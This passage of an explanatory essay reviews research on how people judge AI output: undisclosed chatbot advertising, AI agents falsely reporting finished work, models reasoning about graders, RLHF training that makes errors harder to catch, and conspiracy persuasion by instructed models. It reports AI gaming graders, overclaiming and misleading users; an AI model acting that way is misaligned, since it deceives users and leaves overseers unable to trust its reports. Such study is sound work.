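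A visible ad at least shows users that somebody is paying. The hardest motive to see may be that of whoever wrote the system's instructions, such as a retailer that builds a shopping assistant on another company's model, because users normally can't read those instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude models Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 acknowledges that Mythos 5.1 complies more often than recent Claude models when such instructions call for false statements that seem to do little harm.

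When an assistant doesn't seem to want anything, people have little basis for suspecting a motive. Participants in the fact-checking experiment by Liao and colleagues assumed that a machine would be more objective than a person. *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?* (2026), a small study of a chatbot that recommends products, describes similar reactions. One of its seven users found the answers "transparent and fair", with no apparent "agenda or narrative", and another liked that the chatbot hadn't praised their choice. That second user and one other raised the possibility that a commercial version would steer people towards expensive products, but they didn't suspect the chatbot they were using of doing so.

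### Do people notice hidden advertising?

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive after the experiment. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page and others a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

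Afterwards, participants answered a survey on whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The last column of the table shows the average share of the books they named that were sponsored, counting zero for anyone who had noticed no bias.

| How the system promoted the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Score for identifying them |
|---|---|---|
| Search page ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
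| Chatbot showed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot persuaded, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot persuaded, with instructions to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The low scores in the first two rows are unsurprising, because the promotion there had little or no effect and left little to notice. The third row is more worrying, because only 22.3% of the people in that condition reported any bias, although the chatbot had roughly tripled the rate at which people chose sponsored books. Those who noticed were mostly right about which books it was promoting (80.1% on average), so the main difficulty was becoming suspicious at all.

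Even 22.3% may overestimate how many participants became suspicious unprompted. The survey question raised the possibility of bias, and a participant could have thought back over the conversation and noticed the bias only when answering it.

Hiding the persuasion also made it less effective. The chatbot told to be subtle persuaded 40.7% of participants, compared with 61.2% for the chatbot without that instruction. An advertiser using the subtle chatbot would still sell far more than by ranking its products higher on a search page.

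People can also recognise that an AI influenced them without having noticed it at the time. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, write that many participants in their research on undisclosed chatbot advertising said the AI had influenced their decisions.

The chatbot's sponsored recommendations may still have been accurate. A persuasive chatbot can steer a reader by accurately describing a book's strengths, and participants in every condition were about equally willing to keep their book when the researchers offered them $1 instead. But participants had no reason to ask why they were hearing about that book rather than another.

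### What happens when someone discloses the motive?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. Just before the rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested this kind of disclosure in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. They had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy, and measured how much each person's support changed on a scale from 0 to 100.

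Support for the chatbot's position rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent label identifying it as AI. In every group, 98% to 99% had already realised they were talking to an AI, so the label added nothing. A third group saw the same label with a card quoting the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method of persuasion and the order to conceal its goal. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. They also mentally argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative.

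The researchers presented the conversation to everyone in the experiment, including the group without a label, as outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy". This hint of the motive didn't prevent a shift of more than 12 points. People may need to learn what the chatbot will do to them, not just who sent it, before they use what they know about persuasion. The card combined several pieces of information, so the experiment can't show which one mattered.

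Disclosure appeared to have less effect in the bookshop experiment. The warning and labels reduced the choice of sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. People choosing at random would have picked sponsored books 20% of the time. Measured against that baseline, the warning and labels removed about 14% of the chatbot's influence, whereas the card in the political experiment removed half.

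Differences between the tasks may explain some of this. A reader loses little by choosing a sponsored novel that sounds good, but may resent a campaign that tries to change their politics. The disclosures also differed, since a "Sponsored" label does not reveal that the chatbot has instructions to persuade the customer. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that tests both disclosures on both tasks.

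#### Does disclosure also lower trust in true answers?

A disclosed motive, like a standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes, applies to true and false statements alike. In the political experiment, the chatbot's instructions were to persuade with facts and evidence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not measure belief in its true and false claims separately, so people who saw the card may have dismissed true claims along with false ones.

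Their smaller change of opinion could still be reasonable. Suppose there are ten good arguments about a policy, five on each side, and a chatbot presents the five in favour. Someone who thinks these are a fair sample should become much more supportive. Someone who knows that the chatbot had to argue in favour can believe all five and barely change their opinion, because they would have heard the same arguments whichever side had the better case.

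The bookshop experiment offers weak evidence that disclosing sponsorship also makes some people value a product less even if its description is unaltered. After revealing which books were sponsored, Salvi and colleagues let participants decide again whether to keep their book or take the $1. When the chatbot had only listed sponsored books first, with their original descriptions, the share keeping their book fell by 3.2 points. On the search page, the fall was only 1.2 points and could be due to chance.

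In the three conditions with a persuasive chatbot, the share of people who kept their book fell about 5 points from around 35%, a drop of roughly one in seven. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the warning and labels from the start. Many of them had presumably read the disclosure without applying it to the book they were choosing.

Another weakness of disclosure, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out, is that it depends on what the company or campaign behind the chatbot reports. Readers have to trust that party to be honest about its own motive. The researchers therefore argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

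### When an agent reports on its own work

A builder who says a roof is finished wants to be paid, and most customers know it. In Levine's theory, people are honest when the truth serves their purposes and consider lying when it gets in the way. The truth would get in the way for a person in the position of an AI agent that could not finish a task, because the agent was instructed to complete the task and its training may have rewarded work that looked complete.

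The measured rate of false success reports by agents depends heavily on what researchers count. Anthropic screened the training episodes of Claude Mythos 5.1 for cases it calls "lying about its own work", in which the final report contradicts what the model did. It found such cases in 0.18% of episodes on a set of tasks that earlier models had also trained on, down from 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic designed the screening to flag only clear-cut cases, so the true rate is probably higher.

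Studies with broader definitions give much larger figures. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* examined 435 reports that agents wrote for software developers in real work, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%). The study's scores for its automated detector imply that about one claim in five was unfaithful. Some of those claims may have been true, because the study also counted any that went beyond what the agent's records supported.

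*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* gave 12 models sets of files to review in a deliberately demanding test. A file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. Even so, the agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 reviews. They claimed to have read everything in 409 of those reviews, did not mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in only 152.

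The false claims of completeness mattered because agents that made them missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had put in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had covered every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more (76.8%), but a reader of their reports would have known to look further.

Anthropic's 0.18% figure doesn't contradict these results, because a report can mislead without meeting a strict test for lying, and ordinary training tasks may be easier to finish than long file reviews. Anthropic also has an interest in a low figure. A reader who applies the projected motive model to the company as well as its product has reason to give more weight to the passages that reflect badly on the company, such as its admission about false statements made on instruction.

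#### Do reviewers treat these reports as interested testimony?

Indirect evidence suggests that reviewers mostly don't suspect an AI of having a motive. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* quotes several developers challenging an agent's report, and each had noticed something that didn't fit. One asked, "wait, how did we suddenly go from 6 pending to 14?" (The right number was ten.) Another had run the program again and found it still broken. A third questioned a report of "Done" because the proposed code change still showed conflicts. The agent had passed 225 tests, but it eventually found that it had delivered its work to the wrong location.

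None of these developers complained that the agent would say it had finished whether or not it had. Like the Reddit user with the 15 files, they reacted to reports that didn't match what the agent had done. But these are only a few quotations, all from conversations in which a developer had already found a problem. Developers who routinely distrust such reports might check the work themselves without writing a complaint that researchers could find.

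Bad experiences might lead people to suspect a motive. In the same study, developers expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages while sorting out a false report, compared with 17.90% in other conversations. But developers could be annoyed by an unreliable tool without suspecting that its reports are biased towards good news. A developer who blames a false report on bad luck has no particular reason to doubt the next one.

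### Is "motive" only a metaphor?

One objection to calling an AI agent's report "interested" is that the agent isn't hoping to be paid. If it has no wishes, the term treats a program as a person, and people who accept the comparison may look for the wrong signs, such as evasiveness or an attempt to change the subject.

Some recent evidence makes the comparison less far-fetched. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and their developers can inspect it. Anthropic found that early in the last stage of training, most of Mythos 5.1's long programming episodes contained reasoning about a grader that the task had not mentioned. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls such reasoning metagaming, and separates it from cases where the model acts on it in a way that undermines the evaluation. Anthropic likewise doesn't think the model exploited the grader in most of the episodes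 it flagged.

A known source of bias can justify checking a report, whether or not the reporter has a motive. People who read job references can discount them without thinking that any referee is lying, because applicants choose their referees and most letters are therefore favourable, whatever the applicant is like. Training can bias an agent's reports in the same way. If graders can't tell finished work from work that only looks finished, training will favour reports that make work look finished. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* cites OpenAI's explanation that an earlier model, o3, made false claims about its actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful.

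The study also considers an explanation in which training never rewarded deception. Training tasks may have been easy enough that models always did the work they reported. Training would then not have distinguished doing the work from reporting it done, and the difference would appear only on longer tasks. Unlike a builder who exaggerates to get paid, such an agent would have no motive to deceive. It would report success out of habit, but its reports would be just as unreliable.

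Readers can calculate how much to trust an AI's report without considering its motives. In the file-review test, 32% of all reviews covered every file. Of the 988 reviews with no admitted gap, 366 (37%) covered every file. A reader who saw no admission of a gap should therefore have raised their estimate of the chance that the review was complete only from 32% to 37%. The size of the increase depends on the model. The estimate would have risen from 22% to 23% for GPT-5.6-luna and from 39% to 52% for Claude Opus 5. The test was hard, and the estimates before and after would presumably both be higher on easier work.

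Comparing an AI to a person with a motive is still useful for deciding what to check first. A witness with a stake in the outcome tends to err in one direction, and pressure to look successful should most distort claims such as "all changes are in place". Of the false or unsupported claims that developers challenged and agents then admitted, 69.3% overstated success. That doesn't prove that agents lean towards good news, because developers are much more likely to complain when an agent calls unfinished work finished than when it calls finished work unfinished.

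It also suggests treating an agent's admission of failure somewhat like a confession, since a system under pressure to look successful has less reason to make one. Every admission in the file-review test was correct, but only because the researchers counted a statement as an admission only if the review was incomplete. Training can also change the pressure on an agent. According to the same study, OpenAI reports that it countered false claims like o3's by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. An agent trained this way might begin to report failure on tasks it could have finished, and a reviewer who believed every admission would make the same mistake as the participants who believed false confessions.

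## Why can a false answer look just like a true one?

A reviewer who can't learn much from an agent's motives can still examine its report. A person's wording often helps reveal a false report, because someone who hasn't done the work tends to be vague about it, and someone who doesn't know a subject stumbles over its terms. But a false statement by an AI may be specific and use the subject's terms correctly.

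### Fluency without knowledge

Explaining a difficult subject smoothly takes a person effort and usually some understanding. A language model is built to write smoothly, so it does so whether or not the content is right. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, calls such features "honest non-signals". They are honest because the system really is fluent and helpful and has no visible stake in the answer, but they don't indicate what they would in a person.

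Suppose nine in ten people who understand a tax rule can explain it smoothly, but only three in ten people who don't understand it can. A smooth explanation then triples the odds that the speaker understands the rule. If a language model is equally smooth when it is right and when it is wrong, its smoothness should not change the odds that it is right. A listener who triples those odds anyway is applying to the model a rule that works well for people.

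People have learned to discount some claims that are easy to make, such as an advertiser's boast that a product is the best. Maynard argues that people don't discount AI text in this way because it looks as if it took effort, responds to their own question and comes without an obvious sales motive. He proposes four ways it might get past epistemic vigilance, the monitoring for reasons to doubt that Sperber and his colleagues described.

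A false answer can look true because it is fluent, since people tend to judge statements that are easy to process as truer. Maynard cites a 2015 study by Fazio and colleagues in which this happened even when participants knew facts that contradicted the statement. An AI can also appear warm and competent with nothing at stake. A doctor who refers a patient to a cardiologist shows that she knows the limits of her knowledge, while a model may sound equally sure on subjects where its training data were thin. Users may also leave the evaluation to the AI, for example by asking it whether an argument is sound. Finally, models tend to agree with their users because training rewarded answers that people liked, a tendency called sycophancy. People may detect a human flatterer from signs of calculation, which a model needn't show.

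Maynard presents all this as a hypothesis. It predicts, for instance, that adding hesitation and hedges to AI text will make it less credible, and that people will notice flattery from an AI less often than the same flattery from a person. He also speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable, because they use AI more and trust themselves to catch its mistakes. He expects weaker effects when people have been warned that the system may mislead them, face an important decision, know the subject, compare several sources or get clear feedback about errors.

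The experiments by Jones and colleagues fit that last exception, because a chatbot that was repeatedly wrong lost influence mainly when participants learned the right answers. But Levine's theory predicts the same result, as does any theory in which people learn from feedback. A better test would give people equally fluent text from an AI and from a person, vary its accuracy, and measure whether fluency adds more credibility for one source than for the other.

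### Training can spare the errors that people miss

Developers commonly train language models on people's approval, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare or score answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The developer wants correct answers, but raters can only reward answers that look correct to them. When raters catch an error, they score the answer lower and training makes the error less likely to recur, but an answer with an error they miss can still get the top score.

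Training on human ratings can make errors rarer but harder to spot. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, half obvious and half subtle, and raters catch 90% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. They miss 45 of the 100. If training removes each kind of error in proportion to how often raters caught it, 5 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones remain. The same raters would miss about 32 of those 45, or 72%. The model now makes fewer errors, but the average remaining error is much more likely to get past a reader, even though nobody has tried to deceive anyone.

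In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in two small models. One answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. The other model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests. The evaluators judged work from before and after the training without knowing which was which.

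Training barely changed how often the models were right, but evaluators approved more of their work. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, they accepted 41.0% of its earlier answers and 65.1% of its later ones. The figures were 46.7% and 70.2% with a different reward model, and 29.6% and 47.9% for wrong programs. Student evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds, compared with 540), so they weren't being careless.

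Training changed the model's text in ways that help explain these results. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards it argued more consistently for the wrong answer, which removed a contradiction that might have alerted readers. It also invented more convincing evidence. Its wrong programs became harder to read but often passed every test that the students wrote. In one example, the students accepted the program written after training but not the earlier version, although the later program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests and the earlier one passed 58.3%.

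Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, cast doubt on whether these figures describe ordinary training. They examined the experiment's code and found that it had cut the passages to roughly a tenth of their average length before the language model received them. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to settle the question. The reward model received none of the passage. The language model could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model had no way to identify it, so training could reward little except sounding convincing.

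When Chandna and colleagues switched to a newer language model and supplied the full passages, training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%. They tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation, so they haven't shown how often people would accept the corrected model's remaining errors. They agree that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead. Wen's team told them that it had deliberately limited the information because human evaluators often have limited information too.

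The dispute suggests that the danger depends on whether the grader can find out enough to reward the right answer. A grader who sees only an agent's report has to reward whatever sounds complete.

The same problem applies to automated graders. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives his impression that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. If he is right, the model's remaining errors will be the ones AI graders miss. People might catch some of them, because they don't always miss the same things as a machine.

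### Explanations that support a false claim

Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answers, whether right or wrong. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) measured how much more convincing a false verdict becomes when the AI gives a reason for it. They had 1,192 Americans rate 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw an AI's verdict and could revise their rating. About half the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

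When an AI wrongly called a false headline true, people's belief in it rose by 0.71 points, and by another 0.32 if the AI gave a reason. When the AI wrongly called a true headline false, belief fell by 1.72 points, and by another 0.72 if it gave a reason. People who scored well on puzzles that test whether they stop to reflect were not clearly less affected. People who said they knew more about the topic were slightly more inclined to believe a false headline when the AI gave a deceptive reason for it.

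Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. But someone who already rates a true headline 4 out of 5 can move up only one point when an honest AI confirms it, and can drop three points when a deceptive one denies it, so the result doesn't show that falsehoods are naturally more convincing.

Readers noticed some bad reasoning. When a deceptive explanation did not logically support its verdict, belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower, though the difference for true headlines was not statistically significant. But readers cannot detect an invented fact by checking the logic if the explanation follows from that fact.

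The paper contains a good example of how hard that can be. One of its illustrations labels "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and labels as deceptive the explanation that the box is bright orange so that searchers can find it. Flight recorders are bright orange. Each member of the team had independently checked the explanations, following a fact-checker's instructions, but the mistake still appeared in the published illustration. It did not affect the results above, which come from the headlines.

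#### Misleading people with true statements

An explanation can also mislead without containing anything false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, asked 2,724 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. Each participant then discussed the theory with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which had instructions to argue for or against it. A second AI with web access scored the accuracy of GPT-4o's claims, also from 0 to 100.

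| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief: arguing for | Change in belief: arguing against | Accuracy of claims: arguing for | Accuracy of claims: arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.7 | −12.1 | 70 | 79 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 77 | 89 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.8 | −11.2 | 90 | 91 |

In the first two studies, the model was about as good at spreading a conspiracy theory as at refuting one. But refuting a theory produced very large shifts more often. In the first study, 16% of participants who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 8% of those who heard the case for it.

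Telling the model to be accurate cut the persuasive effect by more than half. In about 15% of those conversations, the model never really argued for the theory and often ended up arguing against it as it brought in accurate facts. But conversations could mislead even when their claims were mostly true. In the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory, belief still rose by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points in the three studies. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression. A reader could check each claim, find it correct, and still reach the wrong conclusion.

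Participants' impressions of the AI did not make them suspicious either. In the first study, they rated its arguments as stronger when it was promoting a theory (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84), and their trust in AI rose more. They considered it about equally unbiased in both cases. But after the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims, belief fell below its starting level.

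The experiment shows that convincing support for a doubtful claim is easy to produce. A model that has to justify a wrong answer it has already picked can use the same suggestive facts. But GPT-4o was instructed to mislead these people, so the experiment can't show how often an AI would do so by accident.

### Does an AI sound less sure when it is guessing?

A false answer can look just like a true one because a model's usual wording can leave out what its internal confidence indicates about which answers are likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, compared models' internal confidence in their answers with the confidence people had in those answers after reading the models' explanations. People overestimated how often the answers were right, and they were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than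 the models' internal confidence was. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

Guessing is still common in late 2026, and varies enormously between models. AA-Omniscience, a test with 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, asks for facts and lets a model decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines its "hallucination rate" as the number of incorrect answers divided by all responses that were not correct:

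incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

The rate therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, from 0% (never) to 100% (always). In November 2026, the rates for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were 59% and 55% at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Two of Google's Gemini 4 models had the lowest rates, at 4%. Two months earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported a fall from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The later 59% may not be a step backwards, because Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions from the test in between.

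Readers can easily mistake a hallucination rate of 59% for the share of answers that are wrong, which is usually much lower. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly at its highest setting, and its net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, was 67. It must have answered about 12% incorrectly and left about 9% unanswered or only partly answered. Its hallucination rate was therefore around 57%, but only about 13% of its full answers were wrong. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

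According to *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, the models answer without supplied documents or tools, so a chatbot that can search the web may guess less often. Some models now decline to answer, by whatever mechanism, almost every time they would otherwise have been wrong. These results count against Maynard's claim that language models have no native mechanism for recognising the limits of their knowledge.

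Guessing has causes in both main stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. *Why language models hallucinate* presents a proof that this process would produce errors even if all the text were true. The argument is that judging whether an answer is valid is easier than writing a valid one, and a model that only ever writes valid answers must, in effect, be able to judge each candidate. Where it can't tell valid from invalid, it will sometimes write something false. It could avoid this by always replying "I don't know", but that would be a poor imitation of most text.

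Later, developers compare models on tests that often give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that such tests reward models for attempting every question. If a model has a 20% chance of being right, guessing scores an average of 0.2 points and declining scores zero. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess averages a loss of 0.6 points, and guessing scores better than declining only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

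### How far can hedged wording help?

Steyvers and colleagues also reworded the explanations to reflect the models' internal confidence. People then estimated accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Hedging can therefore partly solve the problem, provided that the hedges are attached to the claims that are more likely to be wrong.

Suppose an AI report contains 100 claims, ten of them false, and the AI marks 20 claims as uncertain. If the marked claims include seven of the false ones, a reader who checks only those 20 will find seven errors with a fifth of the work of checking everything. If the AI marks claims at random, the same effort will find two errors on average. Marking all 100 would help no more than a general notice that the report may contain errors.

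Even in the good case, three false claims remain among the 80 unmarked ones. The chance that an unmarked claim is false has fallen from 10% to under 4%, so the reader has more reason to believe it and will probably check it less. The remaining errors are ones the model was confident about, such as misconceptions it learned from its training data.

Hedging doesn't prevent paltering, which is misleading people with true statements, because a model can be rightly sure of every fact it has selected. Hedging may also be hard to sustain, because training on human approval could gradually remove the hedges that readers need. Wen and colleagues cite research in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive. To prevent this, developers would have to reward a model for expressing doubt when it was likely to be wrong, which requires graders who know the right answer.

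### When nothing in the text differs

In the extreme case, nothing the reader can see distinguishes false answers from true ones. Every feature of the text is then equally common in both, so if the odds that an answer is true were 9 to 1 before reading, they are still 9 to 1 after an hour of close reading. The reader can believe all such answers or reject some of them, but has no basis for choosing which to reject.

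Most AI errors can be detected by at least some readers. Some contain contradictions or bad logic, and readers who know the subject can spot more. The invented book in Deloitte's report looked ordinary to most people but absurd to Rudge, who knew the supposed author's field.

A short statement about work can read exactly the same whether it is true or false. An agent can report "All 15 files are up to date" after updating all 15 files or only 14. Even an expert couldn't tell which from the wording, because the only difference is in the fifteenth file.

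## Does more suspicion lead to better judgments?

A manager who can't tell false reports from true ones by their wording can become more suspicious of all of them without getting any better at picking out the false ones. Suppose 100 agents each report that their files are up to date, ten of the reports are false, and all 100 read alike. A manager who believes them all is right 90 times. One who rejects half of them at random will, on average, catch five false reports but also reject 45 true ones, and so be right only 50 times.

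### Readiness to doubt and discrimination

Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure how readily people call claims false and, separately, how well they tell false claims from true ones. The theory treats each claim as producing some doubt in the reader, who calls the claim false when the doubt passes a threshold. False claims produce slightly more doubt on average, but some true claims produce more doubt than some false ones. A reader who lowers the threshold therefore catches more false claims but also rejects more true ones.

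Discrimination is the distance between the average doubt that false claims produce and the average doubt that true claims produce. Researchers call it d′ ("d prime") and calculate it from a judge's answers:

d′ = z(share of false claims called false) − z(share of true claims called false)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A judge who calls true claims "false" as often as false ones has a d′ of zero, like the manager with the 100 identical reports.

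People who judge strangers' honesty do only a little better than that. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who had no special training or equipment. On average, they correctly judged about 61% of truths and 47% of lies, with a mean d′ of 0.24. The higher score on truths is an example of the veracity effect, in which truth-biased judges are right more often about true messages than false ones. Levine credits the idea to Hee Sun Park.

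When d′ is 0.24 and half the messages are lies, changing the threshold makes almost no difference to overall accuracy. A trusting judge who rejects 20% of truths would catch 27% of lies, while a suspicious judge who rejects 60% of truths would catch 69%. Both would be right about 54% of the time.

Bond and DePaulo found a similar pattern across the studies they collected. In studies where people caught more lies, they also tended to accept fewer truths (a correlation of −0.53). How often people believed what they heard was almost unrelated to how often they were right (−0.008). Bond and DePaulo conclude that the studies differ mainly in how readily people believe what they hear, and much less in how well they tell lies from truths.

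Differences between individuals can have the same effect. *The Dark Triad and the PID-5 Maladaptive Personality Traits* reports that, among 207 people, those who scored higher on detachment, a tendency to withdraw from others, caught more lies but also rejected more truths. Both links disappeared when the researchers controlled for how readily each person said "lie". A detached reviewer might therefore catch more of an AI's errors than a less detached colleague would, without being better at telling errors from correct statements.

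### What happened when researchers made people suspicious

In *When lovers become leery*, McCornack and Levine (1990) tested 107 unmarried couples, expecting moderate suspicion to make people better at detecting lies. They reported that, under certain conditions, suspicion made people substantially more accurate at detecting a partner's deception.

Levine writes that his understanding of the experiment changed about a decade later, when Park's veracity effect led him to look at truths and lies separately. Suspicion makes people more accurate about lies and less accurate about truths, and the gains and losses average out.

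In 2011, he and Rachel Kim tested this reading against the original idea. They induced three levels of suspicion in 91 participants, who then judged videotaped interviews in which people denied cheating. If moderate suspicion were best, overall accuracy should have peaked in the middle group. The results fitted better with suspicion having opposite effects on accuracy for truths and for lies. With only about 30 people per group, the experiment could have missed a small peak, but it doesn't support the idea that some ideal level of suspicion makes people good judges.

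In *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, Stel, Schwarz and colleagues (2020) review several other studies that found little or no effect of suspicion on accuracy, and one in which suspicion made experts, but not novices, less accurate. They point out that studies which don't separate truths from lies could miss the effect, because opposite changes in accuracy for the two would cancel out in the average.

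### Can distrust make people worse than chance?

Experiments by Stel and colleagues suggest that distrust can do more harm than Levine's account allows. The researchers tried to make some people more distrustful by asking them to squint while they watched videos, and others more trusting by asking them to open their eyes wide. In a pilot study with 24 people, those who squinted rated faces in photographs as less trustworthy.

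In the first experiment, 93 students watched eight people deny stealing $100, four of whom were telling the truth. In the second, each of 54 students watched one of four silent videos of someone describing a film. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how deceptive each speaker seemed.

| Experiment and instruction | Average rating of liars | Average rating of truth-tellers |
|---|---|---|
| 1, squint | 3.27 | 4.15 |
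| 1, eyes wide | 4.22 | 3.27 |
| 2, squint | 3.19 | 5.31 |
| 2, eyes wide | 3.05 | 2.89 |
| 2, no instruction | 3.86 | 3.63 |

In both experiments, squinting participants found the truth-tellers more deceptive than the liars. If distrust only lowered the threshold for judging someone deceptive, they should have found everyone more deceptive. Stel and colleagues suggest that distrust makes people think more deliberately, and so rely more on false beliefs about how liars behave, such as the belief that liars avoid eye contact. In the second experiment, squinting participants mentioned more of these false signs after watching a truth-teller than after watching a liar.

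Levine doubts both the result and the explanation. The reversal in the second experiment was about two standard deviations, whereas people in earlier research could tell lies from truth slightly better than chance. He also argues that eye contact and posture are useless as signs of lying, so relying on them should reduce accuracy to chance, not below it. To do worse than chance, people would need to rely on a strongly misleading sign or judge an unusual set of speakers in which the liars seem more honest than the truth-tellers.

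Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, answer that suspicious people are unsure of someone's motives, while distrustful people already expect the worst, so findings about suspicion need not apply to distrust. They add that one of the signs did point the wrong way, because research suggests that liars move their hands less, although many people think they move them more. Their critic cites a 2005 training experiment by Levine and colleagues as evidence that looking for the wrong signs doesn't push accuracy below chance, but Stel and van Dijk cite the same experiment as an example of below-chance accuracy.

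The reply about hand movements is not very convincing, because only 27.8% of participants mentioned them and reliance on false signs explained only part of the effect. But an unusual set of speakers can't fully explain the first experiment either, because the wide-eyed participants watched the same eight videos and correctly rated the liars as more deceptive than the truth-tellers. The second experiment had only about nine people for each combination of instruction and speaker. A repeat with many more speakers and participants would show whether the reversal is real.

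Both sides agree that distrust makes people worse at recognising the truth. Stel and colleagues note that suspicious people are more willing than distrustful people to look for information. This distinction is useful when reviewing an AI's work, because a reviewer who has already decided that the agent is unreliable may reject its report without opening a file.

### When few of the claims are false

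Suspicion's gains and losses balance only when truths and lies are about equally common. That was true of most of the research, since 343 of Bond and DePaulo's 384 groups of judges saw exactly half lies. For any other mix, Park and Levine's probability model gives the overall accuracy:

overall accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share true) + (accuracy on lies × share false)

Levine's *Deception and Deception Detection* says the formula predicts that truth-biased people become steadily more accurate as the share of honest messages rises. *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, by Levine, Clare and colleagues, reports this linear increase in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants, whether the judges took part in the conversation or only watched it.

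Burgoon, in *Rejoinder to Levine, Clare et al.'s Comparison of the Park-Levine Probability Model*, objects that the model describes accuracy without explaining it. She has a point, because the formula is arithmetic and would hold for any set of judgments. Experiments can test whether accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies each stay the same when the mix of truths and lies changes. Levine expects them to, because truth bias makes people insensitive to deception. According to the reply from Levine's side, *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory*, Burgoon's rival theory holds that people are sensitive to whether someone is telling the truth.

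The formula matters for AI because most of a useful system's claims will be true. The table compares how four readers would handle 10,000 hypothetical AI claims, of which 200 (2%) are false. The first reader believes everything, which is the truth default. The second judges by impression, with Bond and DePaulo's average rates. The third is the suspicious judge described earlier, who catches 69% of falsehoods and rejects 60% of truths. The fourth uses a check, such as looking claims up, that catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of true claims.

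| Method | Overall accuracy | Errors caught | True claims flagged | Share of flagged claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe everything | 98% | 0 | 0 | – |
| Judge by impression | 60.7% | 94 | 3,822 | 2.4% |
| Judge by impression, suspiciously | 40.6% | 138 | 5,880 | 2.3% |
| Use the check | 94.9% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
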